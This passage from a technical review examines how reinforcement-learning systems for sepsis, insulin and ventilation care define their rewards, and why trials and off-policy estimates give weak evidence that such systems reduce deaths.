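If earlier treatment does not help on average, the rule can only help by choosing the right patients or the right moment for each. Choosing patients is unlikely to add much benefit, because the rule selects 87 of every 100. If treating all 100 early left the total number of deaths unchanged but prevented five among those 87, it would have to cause five extra deaths among the other 13, raising their mortality by 38 percentage points. Harm on that scale would be surprising from a drug that doctors already use widely. The rule might still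 help by choosing the right moment, but VASSPR could not test this because it used one fixed threshold at a time.

The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Some patients received similar treatment under both strategies because their doses never reached 0.1 or soon passed 0.4, and doctors could ignore the recommendation. If early treatment lowered mortality by five percentage points but only half the patients were treated differently, the groups would differ by 2.5 points. With 3,959 patients, if mortality were 30%, the difference would have to be almost three points to be statistically significant, and somewhat more when whole hospitals switch together.

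Kalimouttou and colleagues state that bedside use would first require randomized trials. A direct test would give one group vasopressin when the rule recommends it and the other at a fixed dose or by the doctor's judgment. The trial would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%. VASSPR enrolled more than that in 18 months. If the true fall were two percentage points, the trial would need nearly 19,000 patients.

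The software for such a test is under development. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a pilot trial at the Cleveland Clinic that is recruiting 300 patients. A program inside the electronic health record randomly assigns them to early or usual timing of vasopressin. The trial's first aim is to find out whether the program can produce two groups that start the drug at different times. The description mentions no learned rule, but the same tools could deliver one.

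The Bottom Line supports a trial of a learning system in which a person checks each recommendation for danger, but it would prefer a newer method than the one used in OVISS. That method could select, without penalty, treatments that doctors had never given in a particular situation. The review also notes that a system that only decides when to start vasopressin is hard to test, because that decision interacts with every other treatment the patient is receiving.

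### Less fluid and more vasopressor

On average, the AI Clinician also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Two large trials have compared treatment strategies that differ in this way.

CLOVERS, a US trial, compared large volumes of fluid with smaller volumes and greater use of vasopressors. *Study of two sepsis interventions finds identical outcomes* (2023), from VUMC, the medical centre of the trial's senior author, reports nearly identical survival in the two groups.

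The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested a similar question at 51 sites in three countries. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) analysed 963 patients who came to an emergency department in septic shock and had already received about 1,500 mL of fluid. In one group, doctors stopped using fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once, adding small amounts of fluid if needed. In the other, they gave more fluid first and added a vasopressor if that was not enough. Doctors followed the assigned strategy for between 6 and 24 hours.

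| | Early vasopressors | More fluid first |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the next 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to first vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Despite clearly different treatments, the groups did not differ in the main outcome (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more). Patients who died were counted as having zero days, but a few more deaths would change the median little, so CLOVERS is the more direct evidence about survival. Peake and colleagues also cite two pooled analyses of earlier trials. Restricting fluid did not reduce deaths in either, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an important benefit or harm.

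Both trials compared two broad strategies early in treatment and did not test the AI Clinician, which keeps adjusting the doses of both fluid and vasopressors for each patient. Their results make it unlikely that a general shift from fluid to vasopressors would bring the large gains in survival that offline evaluation predicted. If the AI Clinician does save lives, it would have to do so by matching doses to patients, which is also what it has the fewest records to support.

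An advantage of the restricted strategy is that fewer patients developed pulmonary oedema, about 3 against 24. A reward based only on survival would miss this difference unless the oedema led to deaths. A reward based on the SOFA score could even have favoured the other group at first, because more patients in the restricted group received vasopressors, which raise the score. Peake and colleagues also mention a drawback that none of these rewards includes, which is that using vasopressors earlier may increase demand for scarce intensive care beds, where hospitals usually give them.

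### Learned insulin dosing in people

Researchers have tested learned insulin-dosing systems in patients, as well as on records and in simulators. RL-DITR, a system described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its developers tried it in 16 patients. Average daily glucose from finger-prick tests, the main endpoint, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL).

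Patients' glucose fell while they received the learned system's doses, but the trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that those doses work better than a doctor's. Glucose often falls in hospital anyway, because patients eat controlled meals and recover from whatever brought them in, and staff adjust their doses.

The trial's endpoint was glucose, which was also the basis of the system's reward. Such a trial can show whether a policy still reaches its target outside its training data, which matters because real patients skip meals, fall ill and respond to insulin in ways that a model may not capture. But it cannot show whether reaching that target is good for patients. In NICE-SUGAR and ACCORD, intensive treatment lowered glucose, but more patients died than under standard treatment.

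Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. Even if none of them had a severe low, the true rate could be as high as 17% (the 95% upper limit, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A trial comparing a learned system with usual dosing would need many more patients to estimate the rate of severe lows reliably.

Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two further projects from 2024. Jafar and others reported simulated and clinical results for a system that advises people who inject insulin several times a day. The REINFORCE trial used reinforcement learning for a less dangerous task, personalizing the messages that encourage patients to take their medication. A badly chosen message may be ignored, so success with messages is weak evidence that a learned system can dose safely.

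## Which changes to reward design have been tried?

Researchers have tried to improve the reward, mostly to avoid choosing its weights by hand. Some methods base it on doctors' past decisions, while others use survival or a language model's assessment of a patient's care.

### Inferring the reward from doctors' choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from treatment to goal. A designer lists what the reward might contain, and a program looks for the weights that best explain what doctors did. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied this to weaning patients from the ventilator. They used the same kind of reward as Prasad and colleagues and inferred its seven weights. The method has four steps:

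1. Pick a set of weights.
2. Calculate the value Q of each action under those weights.
3. Calculate how probable the doctors' recorded decisions would be if doctors chose each action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ), where α sets how reliably they pick the better one.
4. Try other weights, and favour those that make the recorded decisions more probable.

The weights that Yu and colleagues inferred from doctors' decisions suggested that doctors cared more about stable heart rate and breathing than about the oxygenation criteria. The study then compared how closely the resulting policy and policies trained on fixed weights matched doctors' decisions. A close match is weak evidence of good treatment, because the method chooses its weights to fit the same kind of decisions. As in Prasad and colleagues' study, the reward has no term for death and the data exclude patients who died in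 hospital.

Inverse reinforcement learning can reproduce doctors' errors because its third step assumes that the more common choice is usually the better one. For example, the NICE-SUGAR trial found more deaths among intensive care patients under tight glucose control. Suppose researchers had applied the method before the trial, in a hospital where doctors chose tight control for 90% of patients. With α = 1, it would have given tight control a reward ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 points higher than the alternative.

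More than one reward can also explain the same doctors' choices. Adding a potential-based term, which leaves the best policy unchanged, shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the probabilities in the third step stay the same. For example, a reward for survival alone would explain the choices as well as a reward that adds a potential-based term for lactate.

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used records of 14,012 patients to choose what to include in the reward. With a decision-tree method, they identified blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a measure of how slowly blood clots, as the strongest indicators of mortality. They combined changes in these two with changes in SOFA score, blood pressure and lactate, and inferred the weights from doctors' treatment. They report that the learned policy would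 reduce mortality by a large margin, but they evaluated it with an off-policy estimator of their own design.

This reward has no survival term to compensate if a good predictor turns out to be a poor target to optimize. It also applies tanh to each change, so it has the same round-trip fault as the SOFA-lactate reward.

### Debating which dose is better justified

Debate began as a proposal for training AI systems to act as people intend. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, turned it into a reward for sepsis treatment. At each step, the program in training proposes one dose combination and a baseline policy proposes another. Two further programs take turns citing the patient's measurements, each in support of one proposal. After six of the 44 measurements, a neural network acting as judge decides which treatment has the better justification.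 The program in training gains 5 points if its proposal wins and loses 5 if it does not, and the total reward is

(1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward

where λ sets the influence of the debate. The clinical reward gives ±15 for survival or death and smaller amounts for changes in SOFA.

The judge agreed with the preferred treatment 65% of the time when given six randomly chosen measurements, and nearly 90% of the time when a trained debater chose them. When an adversary supplied half the evidence, the judge still agreed about 85% of the time if the debater had trained against an opponent, but only 38% of the time if it had trained alone. These results suggest that a human reviewer might need to see only a few well-chosen measurements.

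No human judged these debates. For training, Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that the dose a doctor actually gave was always better justified than a random alternative, so the debate reward encodes the doctors' habits, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. The policies' estimated survival was nearly the same as the baseline's, but the estimates came from weighted importance sampling, which tends to favour policies close to doctors' practice.

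Debate points can also outweigh a death. At λ = 0.5, the reward differs by 5 points between winning and losing a debate, and by 15 points between survival and death. Without discounting, winning three debates instead of losing them adds as much reward as saving the patient.

### Using laboratory values only to discard treatments

Multi-objective pruning uses surrogate rewards to narrow the choice of treatments, but not to make the final choice. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) used five rewards for sepsis. One gave +100 for survival and −100 for death at 90 days, and the other four were based on changes in SOFA and lactate over one or two steps. Their program first learns a separate value for each reward. It then draws many random sets of weights, adds up the weighted values, and picks a treatment for each set, usually the one with the highest total.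 It removes any treatment that it never picks. A second program chooses among the remaining treatments using the survival reward alone.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator, where they could observe each policy's results directly. An ordinary program that added the surrogates to its reward was very sensitive to their weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered its return from 2 to −8, while the pruning method gave stable results across a range of weights. They also tested it on records of 20,912 intensive-care stays:

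| Pruning | Treatments left out of 25 | Doctors' choices still available | Estimated value (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best version) | 25 | 100% | 35 ± 21 |
| Light | 19.7 | 95% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49% | 66 ± 19 |

The doctors' value was 51.9. Only the strictest version scored higher, by less than its standard error, and about half the time it had discarded the treatment the doctor gave. These values also come from weighted importance sampling. Pruning made almost no difference to how well the program's values separated patients who lived from those who died.

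Most of the discarded treatments were extreme doses or combinations that Shirali and colleagues considered incoherent, such as little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. That combination may not be wrong, since patients in the ARISE FLUIDS trial who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors did about as well as the others.

Surrogates cannot outweigh a death in the final choice, but they can cause the life-saving treatment to be discarded before that choice is made. Suppose treatment A earns 10 points more than treatment B for saving five more patients in every 100, while B earns 1.1 points more on each surrogate. A has the higher total only if survival gets at least a tenth of the weight. In the simulations, the random weights gave each surrogate ten times as much weight as survival on average. With four surrogates, survival would get at least a tenth in only about 1.5% of draws. If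 the program made 75 draws and always picked the treatment with the higher total, it would discard A about 31% of the time.

### Learning what to avoid

Other methods use no laboratory values in the reward. Shirali and colleagues describe an algorithm by Fatemi and others (2021) that looks for *dead ends*, states from which no treatment can lead to survival. One way to do this is to set the reward to −1 for death and zero otherwise, without discounting. The value of a treatment is then the negative of the lowest probability of death achievable after it. In a dead end, every treatment has a value of −1.

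A system built on this idea can warn against treatments without having to name the best one. If three treatments have values of −0.95, −0.30 and −0.28, it would warn against the first and leave the doctor to choose between the others. Past records may be enough to show that one treatment is very dangerous even when they are not enough to rank two similar ones.

Gaps in the records weaken this approach too. If every recorded patient in some state died, the state looks like a dead end, although an untried treatment might have worked. Deaths after doctors withdrew treatment can create the same impression. Such a false warning could be harmful if it persuaded doctors to give up on a patient. Conversely, a program that overestimates the benefit of a rare treatment may fail to identify a real dead end.

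### Making survival the quantity to calculate

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* replaces the sum of rewards with the probability of leaving intensive care alive. A neural network first estimates the *hazard*, h(s, a), which is the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will die within the next hour. The program then moves each value towards

(1 − h(s, a)) × max Q(s′, a′)

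with Q set to 1 when the patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 at death. In effect, the hazard takes the place of a fixed discount factor. A value of 0.9 should mean a 90% chance of survival, and postponing a death earns nothing.

In records of 18,472 sepsis patients, these values clearly separated survivors from non-survivors. A program trained on ordinary ±1 rewards gave high values even to patients in their last 24 hours of life, with a median above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its hazard network had learned from labelled deaths which patients were about to die. The study does not claim that its policies are better than those of doctors or earlier programs.

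The values may also not be true probabilities. Only 0.07% of the hourly records were deaths, so the researcher trained the network on data with a much higher proportion of deaths. Unless someone corrects for this afterwards, the estimated hazard will be too high. Over an average stay of 141 hours, a true hazard of 0.07% an hour gives a 91% chance of survival, close to the 90% observed, but an estimate of 1% an hour would give only 24%.

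The method as printed also seems to count deaths twice, once in the hazard and again when patients who die in the data reach a value of 0. If 10% of patients in a state die within the hour and the rest are certain to survive, the value would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, instead of 90%. The objective ends when the patient leaves intensive care, and the data excluded patients who died in hospital after that.

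### Learning from discharge summaries

To reward the quality of recovery as well as survival, Tan and colleagues turned to discharge summaries, where doctors describe how a patient's illness and treatment went. A language model read each summary and gave the stay a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden death that different care might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
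| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems, or close to death |
| 4 | Partial recovery |
| 5 | Good recovery |

A second network then learned a reward for each combination of state and treatment. It was trained on pairs of stays to give the higher-scoring stay a larger total reward. Pairs counted more if their scores were far apart and if both summaries contained a lot of information about sepsis care.

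On 150 summaries, the language model's scores exactly matched those of individual doctors 72% of the time, about as often as the three doctors' scores matched each other (74%). The learned reward correlated more strongly than a reward for survival alone with days alive without organ support, a measure of recovery (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less strongly with death.

Some of this evidence is circular. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the patient's condition at discharge, compared with 0.41 for survival alone. But Tan and colleagues measured that condition by where the patient went, such as home, a nursing facility or a hospice. The language model's input included this destination, along with instructions on how to interpret it.

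Because the network takes doses as input, confounding can cause it to learn a reward that penalizes vasopressors. The learned reward did penalize higher doses in patients with low SOFA scores, which might be clinically appropriate or a result of this confounding. For the sickest patients, it favoured moderate doses over minimal ones.

Tan and colleagues used regression to compare the policies. Departing from the new policy was associated with fewer days without organ support and slower recovery from shock, and these associations were stronger than for the other policies. Departing from it was also associated with higher doses, which they took as a sign that the policy achieves good results with less treatment. But if a policy usually recommends low doses, any patient who received high doses was by definition treated differently from the policy's usual recommendations.

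The scores rank all deaths below all survivals, but the learned reward can give a patient who died a higher total than one who lived, because it adds up a separate number for each step. Its correlation with death was only −0.57.

### Having a language model write the formula

medR, from Xu and colleagues, uses a language model to write the reward as computer code. The model first sees statistics on each measurement and chooses seven at most, which doctors then check. It next writes 20 candidate formulas of the form

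r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − cost of the doses

The potential Φ is higher when measurements are closer to healthy values. It gives older measurements less weight and shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage unnecessarily long treatment. Xu and colleagues exclude mortality from the reward but use it to choose among candidate formulas. They look for a formula whose totals are associated with survival and stable SOFA scores, recent measurements, and improvement at low doses.

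The potential terms cancel over a whole stay, except for the first and last, but the dose penalties add up. In the paper's sample sepsis reward, the potential ranges from 0 to 1 and the penalty for the lowest dose of vasopressor is 0.0625 an hour. Sixteen hours at that dose therefore subtract as much reward as the largest possible improvement in health adds. The potential also halves every 48 hours.

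Suppose two patients start with a potential of 0.4. One receives no treatment and dies after six hours, when the measurements alone would give a potential of 0.2. The other receives the lowest dose of vasopressor for 24 hours and has recovered by hour 48, with a potential of 0.8. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the return is −0.23 for the patient who died and −1.49 for the one who recovered.

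Checking candidate rewards against mortality may not catch this fault. Sicker patients receive more drugs, so a reward that only subtracts points for each dose will be lower for patients who die and will seem to track survival well. In practice, Xu and colleagues limited their sepsis policies to treatments similar to those in the records, and the policies still gave vasopressors.

### Is mortality a poor reward for training?

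Xu and colleagues object to using survival as the reward because a strong patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care, so a program trained on survival can learn the wrong lessons. They also object that doctors did not know about a later death when they chose the dose. The first objection is a real problem when data are limited. The second applies to a policy, which can use only what is known at the time, but a reward can use later information because its purpose is to show how the decision turned out.

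Their main evidence is a comparison of policies by weighted importance sampling:

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Changes in measurements only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and measurements | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR (with GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

These scores do not measure survival. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used for the comparison, and the paper does not include it. Nobody had used this reward for training, so no program was scored on the same reward it was trained on. But if the reward mostly counts changes in measurements, it favours programs trained with rewards for such changes, including medR.

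In sepsis, a reward based only on SOFA scored almost as well as medR, and a reward that also included survival scored worse. In dialysis, training on survival alone did as well as medR, but the confidence intervals were wide.

Xu and colleagues also report that policies trained only on survival matched the treatments given to surviving patients less often than medR did. In sepsis the difference was small, 25.4% compared with 27.7%. Agreement with doctors is a poor test of whether a policy would save more patients, especially if the surviving patients might also have survived under other treatments.

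The experiment therefore shows that the choice of reward changes the policy, but not that medR's reward would reduce deaths. A fairer test would also score every policy on survival and on a measure of recovery that none of the rewards used.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Whose judgment the reward encodes | Can something else outweigh a death? | Is the evidence independent of the reward? |
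|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Doctors', within the terms the designer lists | Yes, death has no term | No for ventilation, which used agreement with doctors; doubtful for sepsis |
| Debate | Doctors', assumed always right | Yes, if debates count enough | Partly, through estimated survival |
| Multi-objective pruning | The designer's | Yes, when discarding treatments | No on records, which used the same survival reward |
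| Dead ends | The designer's, that death is what to avoid | No | Only if tested on another outcome |
| Survival probability | The designer's, that leaving intensive care alive is the goal | No | No, it used the same kind of outcome |
| Discharge summaries | A language model's reading of doctors' accounts | Not in the scores, but possible in the learned reward | Partly, but discharge destination appears in both |
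| medR | A language model's, with some checks by doctors | Yes, death has no term | Unclear, because the scoring reward is unpublished |

Using the same outcome for training and testing is less of a problem when that outcome is survival, because survival matters in itself. The remaining difficulty is estimating a policy's effect on survival without running it. The simulator tests of the pruning method and the tests of reward repair on simulated glucose avoided the need for such estimates by running the policies, but a simulator can only reproduce effects that its equations include.
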